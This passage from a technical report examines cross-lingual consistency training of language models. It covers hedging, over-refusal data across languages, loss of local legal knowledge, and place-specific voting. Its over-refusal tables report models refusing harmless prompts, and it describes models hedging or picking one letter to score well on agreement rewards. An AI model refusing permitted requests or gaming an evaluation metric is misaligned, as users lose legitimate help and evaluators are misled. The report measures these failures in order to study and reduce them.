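Developers can tell the two apart by supplying the missing fact and asking again, once with the son doubting and once with him certain. If the answer was truly conditional, the model will give a different verdict each time. If the model hedges again or gives the same verdict both times, its answer did not really depend on the condition. When the answer depends on the place, developers can keep a separate verdict for each place.

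### The same problem in contrast-consistent search

Researchers met an earlier form of this problem when they tried to find out what a model knows without using labels. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, then gives each statement a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise two losses added together:

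$$\underbrace{\big(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big)^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The probe gives probability $p(x^+)$ to the "yes" statement and $p(x^-)$ to the "no" statement. The first loss is zero when the two add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, which is its equivalent of "it depends". Burns and colleagues added the second loss to prevent this.

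| Probe's answers for "yes" and "no" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second row shows why the confidence loss alone doesn't work either. It is zero for a probe that labels both statements false, even though those labels contradict each other.

A probe could also bring both losses to zero by giving 1 to every "yes" statement and 0 to every "no" statement, whatever the question. To make this harder, the method normalises the internal states of the "yes" statements and the "no" statements separately, which removes the average difference between the two groups.

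*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes evidence that much of the method's performance comes from the paired statements and standard unsupervised learning, and that the consistency loss may not be very important. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left after normalisation, which may be false. Any feature that takes opposite values in the two statements can satisfy both losses, even if it has nothing to do with truth. The paper adds a clustering step to the normalisation to remove other prominent features.

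Rewarding confidence can stop a model from hedging on moral verdicts without improving those verdicts. For example, a model that always sides with the person telling the story would be confident and consistent across languages.

### Refusals of harmless requests after multilingual safety training

No published study appears to have measured hedging before and after agreement training on normative questions. The closest evidence comes from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in many languages. Models trained this way commonly refuse harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. Because safety training uses labelled examples, it can't show what a label-free agreement reward would do, but it does show how unevenly refusals can change across languages.

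In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained small open models in two stages. They first fine-tuned each model on refusals of harmful prompts, helpful answers to harmless ones and general instructions, then applied DPO to pairs of the model's own answers. To measure over-refusal, they replaced the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones, keeping the wording similar. The table gives the percentage of these harmless prompts that each model refused, in English and on average across the other languages in a 60-language test.

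| Model | English, before | English, fine-tuned | English, after DPO | Others, before | Others, fine-tuned | Others, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 20.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 33.0 | 16.4 | 7.7 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

Olmo's refusal rate in English stayed at about 10% throughout, while its rate in other languages rose tenfold after fine-tuning and was still seven times the original after DPO. On a second set of prompts in 44 languages, fine-tuning cut Olmo's refusal rate in English from 12.9% to 6.0% but raised it in the other languages from 3.1% to 20.2%. A developer who tested only in English would have concluded that the training made Olmo more helpful. The effect depends heavily on the model. Apertus 8B also refused more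 outside English after fine-tuning, but after DPO both Apertus models refused less than before training, in English and in the other languages.

These percentages probably overstate over-refusal. When safety experts reviewed a sample of the prompts in 11 languages, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Mislabeled prompts are less likely to explain the rise in Olmo's refusals, because the prompts were the same before and after training.

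*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) breaks down refusals by language for four larger models. It compares each model with a version stripped of the internal direction most associated with refusing. The next table shows the percentage of prompts the original models refused on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts close to the line between safe and unsafe. Each figure comes from 100 prompts.

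| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Chinese | 10 | 25 | 37 | 22 |
| French | 33 | 23 | 46 | 15 |
| Vietnamese | 19 | 26 | 53 | 16 |
| Arabic | 14 | 25 | 46 | 14 |
| Korean | 11 | 25 | 33 | 9 |
| Thai | 7 | 16 | 41 | 10 |
| Ukrainian | 19 | 39 | 52 | 9 |

The model versions without the refusal direction refused at most 5% of the prompts in any language, so safety training accounts for most of the refusals. Gemma refused more than twice as often in Vietnamese as in English. Qwen3 refused less in most other languages than in English, though with 100 prompts a gap of a few points could be due to chance. The amount of training text doesn't explain the pattern, since French has plenty of it and Llama refused more in French than in any other language.

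Counting refusals also misses answers that comply but give less help than they could. On an easier set of prompts, Llama refused 1% in both English and Korean, with or without the refusal direction. A language model judge still scored the helpfulness of the version without it at 43.2 in English and 56.2 in Korean, where 50 means the two versions were equally helpful. Yoon and colleagues found that when both versions answered, the judge's preferences depended mostly on how practical and complete the answers were.

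*Who Bridges Safety?* reports over-refusal for its own training method, which uses English as the anchor, on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma 2 9B and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3 8B. If the test used all 250 prompts, Qwen3's refusals rose from 4 to 14. The paper describes the rates as low and comparable to the original models', which is fair for two of the three. It doesn't split them by language, so we can't tell whether refusals rose more in the weaker languages. On ordinary multilingual exam questions, all three models refused less than 1% of the time before and after training, so testing on such questions alone would have missed the change in Qwen3.

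### A test for evasion

The developer should run the same questions before and after training and sort the answers into five groups: committed verdict, conditional answer, empty hedge, refusal and unreadable answer. A language model can do the sorting if a speaker of each language checks a sample. The developer should then compare the before and after counts separately for each language, because an average over languages could hide a change like Olmo's.

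Control questions with settled answers make the hedge rate easier to interpret. If a model starts hedging on whether the fare protester was allowed to throw a brick through the politician's window, it is hedging too much. The set should also include some unsettled points of law, where "no verdict" is right, so that a model that always gives a verdict doesn't get a perfect score.

The most useful questions come in pairs with one decisive fact reversed. For example:

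- Under German law, is a will valid if the person wrote it by hand and signed it, with no witnesses? (Yes.)
- Under German law, is a will valid if the person typed it on a computer and signed the printout, with no witnesses? (No.)

For a moral pair, the developer could keep the brick and the empty office but change the reason for throwing the brick. In the second version, a fire has broken out and a passer-by throws it to reach an extinguisher inside. A model passes a pair only if it gets both verdicts right, so one that always gives the same answer fails.

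| What the model does | Agreement across languages | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "it depends" | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers "not permitted" | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses at random between two verdicts | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the facts and judges correctly | 100% | 100% |

With 50 pairs, a model that guesses will pass 20 or more only about 1.4% of the time. The developer should also add some pairs that differ in an irrelevant detail, such as a street name, and check that the verdict stays the same. Otherwise a model that changes its verdict whenever the wording changes would look better than it is. The developer also needs to check the questions in every language, because a translator could easily lose the difference between a handwritten will and a typed one.

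Agreement should count only committed verdicts. Suppose a developer asks 200 settled questions in two languages and gets these invented results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages give a verdict | 160 | 60 |
| Both give a verdict and the verdicts match | 112 | 42 |
| Both languages hedge | 10 | 120 |
| Only one language hedges | 30 | 20 |
| Agreement with hedges counted as answers | 61% | 81% |
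| Agreement among committed verdicts | 70% | 70% |
| Matching verdicts as a share of all questions | 56% | 21% |

Agreement appears to rise by 20 points when hedges count as answers, but the model's committed verdicts match no more often than before.

Agreement among committed verdicts can also mislead, because it rises if the model stops answering the questions on which its verdicts differed between languages. If all 48 mismatches turned into hedges and nothing else changed, this measure would rise from 70% to 100%, although no verdict had changed sides. The figure in the last row of the table would stay at 56%, because it rises only when more questions get the same verdict in both languages. That makes it the safest single figure to report. Unsettled questions have to be left out of it, because a correct "no verdict" would count against the model.

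### Remedies and their costs

**A drift penalty** discourages the model from moving away from its original answers. It can slow a rise in hedging, but only by holding back agreement as well. In the English and Swahili example, the hedge would still take over completely as the pool shifted towards it, even with a weight of 1, a thousand times the one Elhady and colleagues used. With a weight of 2, the hedge would settle at 47%, but English would still favour "not permitted" and Swahili "permitted", each by five to one.

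The hedge also gains probability under Liu and colleagues' method, which multiplies each answer's original probabilities in the two languages. The product is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ for the hedge and $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ for each verdict. After rescaling, the hedge rises from 40% to 62% in both languages.

**Forced choice** removes the hedge from the options. It is easy to do and works well for measuring which way a model leans, but it is risky when users see the result. A model that leans 51 to 49 gives the same answer as one that leans 99 to 1, so forced choice can make a model look more confident than it is. On an unsettled point of law, every forced verdict is wrong. In training, a model can still earn the highest reward by giving the same answer to every question, such as "not permitted".

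**A reward for commitment** works like the confidence loss in contrast-consistent search. The developer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every hedge. When answers split evenly between two verdicts, their average reward is $\log 0.5$, about −0.69, the lowest possible with two verdicts. A penalty of 0.7 therefore makes committing always better than hedging, even on questions that nobody can settle. With a penalty of 0.5, a unanimous hedge still scores higher than any split closer to even than about 80/20. With either penalty, a unanimous verdict gets a reward of 0, so the model does best by converging on one side whether or not that side is right.

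Rewarding a model for committing to an answer is safer when someone has checked which questions deserve one. In the DPO stage of Neuwinger and colleagues' training, for example, 53,184 of the 58,272 preference pairs for one Apertus model trained it to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal on a harmless prompt. Refusals in languages other than English fell in all four models at that stage, although Olmo's remained high. With this check, however, the method is no longer label-free. Reversed-fact pairs are an easy source of labels because the developer knows the right verdicts when writing them, but pairs used in training can't be used in the test.

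**An abstention budget** limits how often the model may decline to give a verdict. If a lawyer reviews 200 typical questions and finds 16 unsettled, the budget might be 8%. It should apply to each language separately, because otherwise the model could use all of it on Swahili and answer every question in English. A budget doesn't ensure that the model declines the right questions. The model may decline ones that sound controversial while confidently answering ones that the courts have left open.

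The developer can avoid some of that by using software to control when to abstain. The model answers each question ten times in each language under forced choice. The software then withholds the verdict on the 8% of questions with the narrowest majorities and tells those users that the answers differed. This still misses cases where the model makes the same mistake in every language, because those questions have the widest majorities.

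## Measure what local variation is lost

Training can also raise agreement by replacing an answer that was right for one country with an answer that is right for another. Tests for hedging would not detect this, because the model still gives a firm verdict.

CALM, the pooled reward and DCO use only how often the model gives each verdict in each language. They therefore make the same correction whether a pattern of verdicts comes from a misreading or a local rule.

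Suppose a developer asks whether a handwritten will with no witnesses is valid, and the model answers "valid" 90% of the time in German and 20% of the time in English. If the question specifies German law, "valid" is right in both languages and most of the English answers are wrong. But if the question names no country, and the German speaker lives in Germany and the English speaker lives in England, most answers in both languages are right. In both cases, the target under DCO with equal strengths is 69% "valid" in each language.

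| | Question names German law | Question names no country |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before training | 55% | 85% |
| Average accuracy after training | 69% | 50% |
| Chance that a German and an English answer match, before | 26% | 26% |
| Chance that a German and an English answer match, after | 57% | 57% |

Agreement rises by the same amount for both questions, although training improved the answers to the first and made the answers to the second worse. CALM and the pooled reward would do no better on the second question, because they would push both languages towards "valid", which is wrong for the English speaker.

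Liu and colleagues warn that strict consistency could erase legitimate differences. In the DCO paper's impact statement, they ask future researchers to "distinguish undesirable inconsistency from meaningful cultural divergence". With DCO, whoever picks the training questions has to make that distinction. Even a careful choice may not be enough, because training on some questions can change the answers to others, so the developer also has to measure what local variation was lost.

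### What alignment cost in six languages

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured the loss of local variation in Gemma 3 12B. It separated questions with the same answer everywhere, such as what percentage of the body is water, from questions whose answers vary by country, such as "What is the emergency number?"

Global MMLU, a translated exam with 14,042 four-option questions in each language, measured universal knowledge. BLEnD, which has about 18,000 to 21,000 questions per language on everyday life in different regions, measured local knowledge. The country names were removed from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language. In Spanish, only the answer from Spain counted as right, and in Arabic only the answer from Algeria. The other languages were Chinese, Greek, Indonesian and Korean.

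They call the change in exam accuracy transfer and the change in BLEnD accuracy localisation, and plot one against the other to show what each method gains and loses. They tested four methods:

- Multilingual instruction tuning trains the model on 6,000 English requests and responses, together with their translations into the six languages.
- Cross-lingual optimisation trains on the same material and adds a form of DPO, which teaches the model to prefer a response in the language of the question over the same response in the other language.
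- Middle-layer alignment alternates ordinary training with a step that makes the model's internal states for a sentence and its translation more alike. It does this halfway through the 48 layers in which the model processes text.
- English steering doesn't train the model. While the model answers, software adds a vector to its internal states, equal to the average difference between English questions and their translations.

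| Version of the model | Exam accuracy | Change | BLEnD accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% | | 47.6% | |
| English steering | 59.1% | +0.3 | 47.0% | −0.6 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 59.7% | +0.9 | 46.9% | −0.7 |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8% | +1.9 | 44.3% | −3.4 |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2% | +2.3 | 45.0% | −2.7 |

All four methods raised exam accuracy and lowered BLEnD accuracy, and the two that raised exam accuracy most also lowered BLEnD accuracy most. The losses varied widely between languages. Cross-lingual optimisation lowered BLEnD accuracy by 0.7 points in Chinese but by 7.2 points in Arabic, from 38.9% to 31.7%. About 40% of the BLEnD questions included an option associated with the United States or Britain, and all three training methods made the model choose that option more often when it answered in other languages.

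None of the four methods rewards matching verdicts, so the study shows a risk for CALM or DCO but doesn't measure their effect. It also covers only one model. The training conversations were translated from English, so their topics may account for part of the loss.

A model can also score well on BLEnD by guessing where the user lives. A model that assumes every Spanish speaker lives in Spain gets full marks, although it would give a Mexican user the wrong answer. A lower score could therefore mean that the model has lost knowledge of how people live in Algeria, or only that it no longer assumes Arabic speakers live there. The second would be a smaller problem, and an improvement if the model asked where the user lives. Here, though, the model moved towards American and British answers, which suit Algerians even less.

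### How much steering recovered

Han and colleagues then tested whether the local knowledge was still in the model. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states on the same questions with and without the country name, and added this localising vector while the model answered questions that named no country.

In the instruction-tuned model, adding the localising vector at layer 20 raised BLEnD accuracy only from 46.9% to 48.1%, while adding it at layer 28 raised accuracy to 54.5% and left the exam score almost unchanged. English steering worked best at layer 20. In the earlier layers, the English and localising vectors lay close to the same line, so adding one interfered with the other, but at layer 28 they were nearly perpendicular.

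The method that Han and colleagues propose, surgical steering, adds the English vector at layer 20 and the localising vector at layer 28.

| Version of the model | BLEnD accuracy without steering | With surgical steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 55.4% |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 46.9% | 54.4% |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 44.3% | 50.9% |

Steering made both the original model and the model trained with cross-lingual optimisation better at local questions, but it did not close the gap that training had opened. The trained model was 3.4 points behind the original before steering and 4.5 points behind when both were steered. Every steered model beats the unsteered original, but the fair comparison is with the steered original, because steering improves that model too.

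Han and colleagues conclude that alignment mostly suppresses local knowledge but destroys some of it. The claim that some is destroyed is less certain, because a different recovery method might bring back more. The localising vector imitates the effect of naming the country, so a system that knows the user's country can name it in the question instead.

### Direct tests of agreement training

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, found much smaller losses. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on questions that have the same answer everywhere, using DCO or a form of DPO that treats the English answer as preferred. They tested the models on local questions, again without country names.

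One test was GeoMLAMA, which has 125 questions about local facts and customs. The English-anchored method changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.0 points. DCO's effects were mixed, and one of the largest drops was 2.6 points, in Gemma 3 4B. Qi and colleagues also selected the questions whose correct answers differ between two languages and tested Qwen 2.5 7B on them.

| Questions with different right answers | Number | Change in RankC after DCO | English accuracy | Accuracy in the other language |
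|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100 | +4.8 | 36.0%, then −0.2 points | 56.0%, then +0.5 points |
| English and Persian | 60 | +2.4 | 21.7%, then +0.6 points | 15.8%, then +1.7 points |

Agreement rose on questions where the answers should differ between languages, but accuracy barely changed. This can happen because the model was wrong on most of these questions in three of the four columns of answers, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. The sets are also too small to rule out the losses that Han and colleagues saw, since 3.4 points is only three or four questions in a hundred.

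On BLEnD, where the models wrote their own answers, DCO changed accuracy outside English by less than one point in seven of nine comparisons. The largest drop was 4.3 points, in Gemma 3 4B after training on commonsense questions. Qi and colleagues think this may be a sign of over-alignment in open-ended answers. Three of the five researchers also helped develop DCO.

Local knowledge may have survived because the training barely affected it. Models trained on simple facts became hardly more consistent on exam questions. Consistency carried over better when both sets of questions used lettered options, but the gain was still smaller than on the questions used in training. Qi and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could separate culture-dependent questions from the others, using either their wording or the model's internal states. They suggest that this difference may limit how far consistency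 spreads, but caution that the classifier may be relying on surface differences such as place names.

A developer who trains on legal verdicts can't count on the same protection. Legal questions with settled answers and contested moral questions may use similar wording and the same options, "permitted" and "not permitted", which would make them harder to tell apart than a question about a capital city and one about table manners.

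### When agreement spreads local knowledge

Agreement training can also carry local knowledge into English. A model may know more about Korean customs when asked in Korean, in which case using Korean as the teacher language improves its English answers. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) chose the teacher language separately for each question, using Llama 3.1 8B.

1. The model wrote questions about local customs, and Google Translate put each one into the main language of the country concerned.
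2. The model answered each question several times in English and several times in the local language.
3. Software turned the answers into vectors and measured how similar they were within each language. The language with the more similar answers became the teacher.
4. The teacher's most typical answer became the reference, and Google Translate put it into the other language.
5. The model wrote a critique of one of its own answers in the weaker language, comparing it with the reference. Training then taught it to produce the critique and the corrected answer.

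The researchers tested the model on BLEnD questions about 16 regions, asked in English and in the local language. The scores are the percentage of the model's answers that matched an answer local people gave.

| Region and local language | English, before | English, after | Local language, before | Local language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (Spanish) | 52.7 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 52.0 | 59.4 | 53.7 | 52.2 |
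| China (Chinese) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 60.1 | 55.7 |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 35.4 | 38.9 | 24.6 | 21.3 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 40.7 | 44.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Average of all 16 regions | 53.6 | 58.9 | 45.7 | 45.9 |

English answers improved for every region. The average gain is 5.03 points in the abstract, but 5.37 when calculated from the averages in the results. About three of those points come from choosing the steadier language as the teacher. The English average still reached 55.9 when the researchers picked the reference answer at random, which they credit to the critiques.

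The local-language average, which looks flat, includes Britain and the United States, where the local language is English. Across the other 14 regions, it slipped from 40.7 to 40.5, and scores fell in nine. Most of the gains came from Spanish. After training, questions about Ethiopia got a matching answer 1.7% of the time when asked in Amharic, compared with 44.7% in English.

Soegeng and colleagues blame the losses on a lack of training examples in the weaker languages. Algeria supplied 1,348 of the 5,007 examples about local culture, Ethiopia 91, and Assam and West Java one each. But China supplied 883 and its score in Chinese still fell by 4.4 points, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. The method also lowered the average score on Global MMLU, a test of general ability, from 54.8% to 53.4%.

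### Arguments for uniform answers

The most natural argument for giving the same answer in every language is equal treatment. Two tenants with identical leases in the same Berlin building may ask, one in German and one in Turkish, whether the landlord can keep their deposits. If the answer is no in German and yes in Turkish, the Turkish speaker may give up money they are legally owed. Resck and colleagues give a milder case, in which a model told that its user is British recommends Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. They treat this as a failure to follow instructions, since the user's identity is known and only the language has changed.

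The reply is that equal treatment requires the same answer for the same case, and a tenant in Vienna is in a different case because Austrian law applies. Resck and colleagues also point out that a model can give a user from Mexico the American answer in every language. That model would be perfectly consistent but would still ignore who the user is.

Uniform answers are also more predictable, so a company with staff in five countries can check one answer and know what all of them will be told. But people who ask legal questions usually need to predict what a court will do, and a uniform answer makes that harder wherever the local court follows a different rule.

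Giving the same answer in every language also stops people from picking the language that gives the answer they want. A landlord who wants to give only one month's notice could ask in seven languages and show the tenant the one answer that allows it. This resembles forum shopping, where a party picks the court most likely to rule in its favour. Agreement training would stop the landlord from doing this, although they could still rephrase the question until the answer changed. Tying the answer to the property's address would also stop it, and tenants elsewhere would keep the answers that are right for them. The landlord could give a false address, but then the tenant could see that the answer was about another place.

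### Arguments for variation

One argument for preserving local variation is self-government. If a parliament has decided that landlords must give three months' notice, people there are entitled to live under that rule. Many will act on a model's answer without reading the statute. If everyone gets the answer that one month is enough, because that is the rule in most countries, the parliament's decision loses some of its effect without anyone voting to change it.

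A universalist can object that some local rules are unjust and that a model shouldn't help enforce them. Separating the legal and moral parts of the question answers much of this objection, because a model can accurately report what a law requires and still say that the law is wrong. The objection is stronger when the user wants help carrying out the rule.

Differences in law are the least disputed reason for variation, as the rules on handwritten wills show. Official standards can also differ, even when they are based on the same evidence. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares guidelines for treating osteoporosis. The American guideline estimates fracture risk from about ten variables in addition to bone density, while the guideline for German-speaking countries uses about fifty.

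Pluralists go further and defend variation between countries on moral questions that no statute settles. If one model advises hundreds of millions of people and always gives the same weight to family duty, their views may converge on its answers. Disagreement between communities also helps people find mistakes, because a view that most people reject sometimes turns out to be right.

Farid and colleagues found that a model's answers differ between languages in ways that often don't match differences between the communities. A developer who keeps every difference for the sake of pluralism may mostly be preserving the model's misreadings.

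The arguments for uniform answers and for local variation conflict mainly when people in the same place disagree on a moral question, or when the system doesn't know where the user is.

Professionals disagree about whether medical answers should vary by language. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. About 81% of the anthropologists wanted answers to follow the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language, while 61% of the language-technology researchers and 54% of the medical professionals wanted the same answers in every language. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany preferred consistency, but 57% in the United States preferred adaptation. The survey linked culture to language, so respondents who wanted answers to follow the patient's country could say so only under "other".

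### Score local questions before and after training

A developer can measure how much local variation is lost to agreement training by testing the model on questions whose answers rightly differ by place, and keeping those questions out of training.

1. Choose legal issues on which two or more places have opposite rules, and balance the set so that half the right verdicts are "permitted". A model that has learned one country's rules for everybody will then score about 50%. *CrossLex*, the set of questions on three legal systems, could supply many of them. For moral questions, use the judgements of named groups, such as the native speakers in UniMoral.
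2. Ask people from each place to write or check the answers. Bui and colleagues describe a test that marked down dietary advice suited to India because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States. A language model is a poor substitute for these people. When Bui and colleagues gave 11 models the survey and told them to answer as medical professionals, 84% of the answers favoured consistency, compared with 54% of the real professionals'.
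3. Keep whole issues out of training, in every language. If the model trains on a German question about wills, its English translation can't be in the test. Use the same verdict options as in training, because that is where changes are most likely to spread.
4. Write each question in two forms, one that names the place and one that doesn't, and ask both in every language.
5. Record the scores for each language before training, then run the same prompts with the same settings afterwards.

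The two forms of the question separate a loss of knowledge from a change in how the model guesses the place. Suppose two training runs give these invented results:

| | Before training | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across languages on fixed questions | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Right verdict when the question names the place | 72% | 71% | 58% |
| Right verdict for the country usually linked to the language, when no place is named | 61% | 44% | 45% |

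In run A, the model can still state each country's rules but no longer uses the language of a question to choose the country. The developer can fix this by asking users where they are. In run B, the model has lost much of its information about the rules, and asking won't restore it. Someone who saw only the agreement gain would think both runs had gone equally well.

Agreement can rise because a model has stopped answering properly. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, a method that adjusts the model's internal states raised RankC by 26.5 points in Aya-Expanse 8B, but accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing, because the model chose nearly the same letter every time.

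A low score before training makes the comparison less useful. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that models already understate moral differences between cultures. If a model gives everybody the same verdict before training, training can't remove much variation, so finding no loss isn't reassuring.

The test also needs enough questions to distinguish a real loss from chance. On 200 questions, a loss of 3.4 points is about seven answers. If 30 answers changed, 19 from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that bad about 10% of the time. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, chance would almost never produce it. A developer who can't collect that many should report the result as uncertain.

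Somebody from each place should also read a sample of the answers that changed. For example, a German answer that no longer mentions the notary may be worse advice even if its verdict is still right. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six languages, found systematic differences between languages, including in the institutions the model referred users to. It argues that automated measures can detect such differences but that interpreting them takes expert judgement.

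The developer should decide before training how large a loss is acceptable, for example no more than two points in any language on questions that name the place. If a run exceeds the limit, the developer can remove training questions that don't name a place, lower the strength parameters or stop training earlier. The developer can also leave the model as it is and combine its answers separately for each place.

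## Aggregate separately for each place

A cross-lingual vote can go wrong when the right answer depends on the place, because changing the language may also change which law the model applies. Developers can avoid this by specifying the place separately from the language. They can then expect the same verdict in every language for a given place, but allow verdicts to differ between places.

Some researchers already measure models this way. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had models answer a values questionnaire as people from different countries, then averaged each country's results over all the prompt languages to see whether they converged across languages. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) crossed two languages with three nationality settings (Chinese, American or none) and ran each survey 20 times per combination. Both studied the values that models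 express. No published study appears to have used a grid of languages and places to choose verdicts on moral or legal questions.

### The procedure

1. Find the locale. The question may already contain it, for example in the address of a rented flat. If it doesn't, ask for the fact that decides which law applies, such as where the person lived when they signed the will.
2. State the place in the prompt in every language, as precisely as the law requires. "The United Kingdom" is too broad for a question about wills, because in Scotland a signed will can be valid without any witness.
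3. Sample the model several times in each language, with one place per prompt.
4. Vote within the place, using the same verdict options, threshold and rules for refusals as in any other vote. The weights can differ by place, so German might count for more in questions about German law.
5. Return the verdict with the place in front of it, as in "Under German law, yes". If several places matter to the user, return a table with one row for each.

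If the system doesn't know which place a question is about, it can work out the answer for the most likely places before asking the user. An unsigned will is invalid in France, Germany and England, so a user who asks about one can get an answer right away. If the answers differ, the system should ask which place the user means. A system that can't ask, such as one that answers emails in a single reply, can return a short table of answers and name the places it covers.

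Wang and Suresh (2026) give similar advice in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, but warn that frequent questions burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms, and that long comparisons are hard to read.

### Three languages by three jurisdictions

Suppose a developer asks a model whether a handwritten will with no witnesses is valid. One version of the question names no place, and three others each name a different place. The developer asks each version ten times in each language. The table gives invented counts of "valid" answers out of ten.

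| Language of the question | No place named | France | Germany | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 9 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| German | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| English | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Vote | Valid, 2 to 1 | Valid, 2 to 1 | Valid, 3 to 0 | Not valid, 3 to 0 |

When the prompts don't name a place, the vote returns "valid", which is wrong for anyone whose will falls under the law of England and Wales. Once the prompts name the place, the vote is right in all three columns.

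The English answer is outvoted two to one in both the France column and the column with no place. In the France column, the vote corrects an error, because the model applied the English witness rule to a French will. In the column with no place, the vote rejects an answer that is right for England.

The three columns with named places take 90 runs. If the developer already knows the place, one column is enough, and it takes 30 runs, the same as an ordinary vote in three languages.

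### Split the disagreement into parts

The grid also lets the developer measure how much of the disagreement comes from language and how much from place. One simple measure is the chance that two answers drawn at random have different verdicts. For verdicts $y$ with shares $p(y)$, it is

$$D = 1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$$

Let $D$ be this chance over the whole grid, $D_c$ the chance among all the answers about place $c$, and $D_{lc}$ the chance within a single cell, where both the language $l$ and the place are fixed. A bar means an average. If every cell has the same number of samples, then

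$$D = \underbrace{\overline{D_{lc}}}_{\text{reruns}} + \underbrace{\left(\overline{D_c} - \overline{D_{lc}}\right)}_{\text{language}} + \underbrace{\left(D - \overline{D_c}\right)}_{\text{place}}$$

None of the parts can be negative, because mixing groups with different shares never lowers the chance of a mismatch.

In the three named columns, 54 of the 90 answers are "valid", so $D$ is $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 48\%$. The same calculation gives 32% for France, 18% for Germany, and 18% for England and Wales, an average of about 23%. Within single cells, the average is about 16%. So 16 points of the disagreement come from reruns, 7 from language and 25 from place.

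Training should remove the language part of the disagreement and, on settled law, the rerun part too. The place part should stay, and here it should grow, because a model that answered every cell correctly would have a total disagreement of 44%, all of it due to place. The total would hardly change as the model went from frequent errors to none, so a developer who tracked only the total would miss the improvement.

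A large place part does not prove that the model has the right rules. If the model swapped them, requiring witnesses in France and Germany but not in England, the place part would also be 44%. The developer still has to check each column against the law.

On moral questions, the developer can compare the place part with surveys. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90 societies about how appropriate people find everyday behaviour. Every model estimated less variation between societies than the survey measured, and changing the prompt did not remove the shortfall. The place part is therefore likely to be too small, at least for norms of this kind.

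### An agreement reward that applies within a place

The pooled reward of Elhady and colleagues can take the same form. Instead of pooling a question's answers over all prompts, the developer pools only those whose prompts name the same place:

$$R(y \mid c) = \log \hat{q}_c(y), \qquad \hat{q}_c(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\hat{p}(y \mid k, c)$$

Here $\hat{p}(y \mid k, c)$ is the share of answers in language $k$ that give verdict $y$ when the prompt names place $c$, and $L$ is the number of languages. The rewards in the will example show the difference.

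| Verdict | One pool for all places | France | Germany | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | −0.51 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Not valid | −0.92 | −1.61 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

With a single pool, the model gets a higher reward for "valid" even when the prompt is about England and Wales, so training would push the nearly perfect answers for that place towards the wrong verdict. With a separate pool for each place, training pushes the answers towards the leading verdict there. The developer can make the same change to direct consistency optimisation (DCO) by multiplying only probabilities from prompts that name the same place.

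Pooling answers separately for each place doesn't fix the reward's other faults. It still favours hedged answers that agree across languages, and if the model applied the English witness rule to France in all three languages, training would reinforce that mistake.

On contested moral questions, the reward would also push each place towards one verdict, even if its people are split. The developer can leave those questions out, or subtract the logarithm of the verdict's share in the language that produced it:

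$$R(y \mid l, c) = \log \hat{q}_c(y) - \log \hat{p}(y \mid l, c)$$

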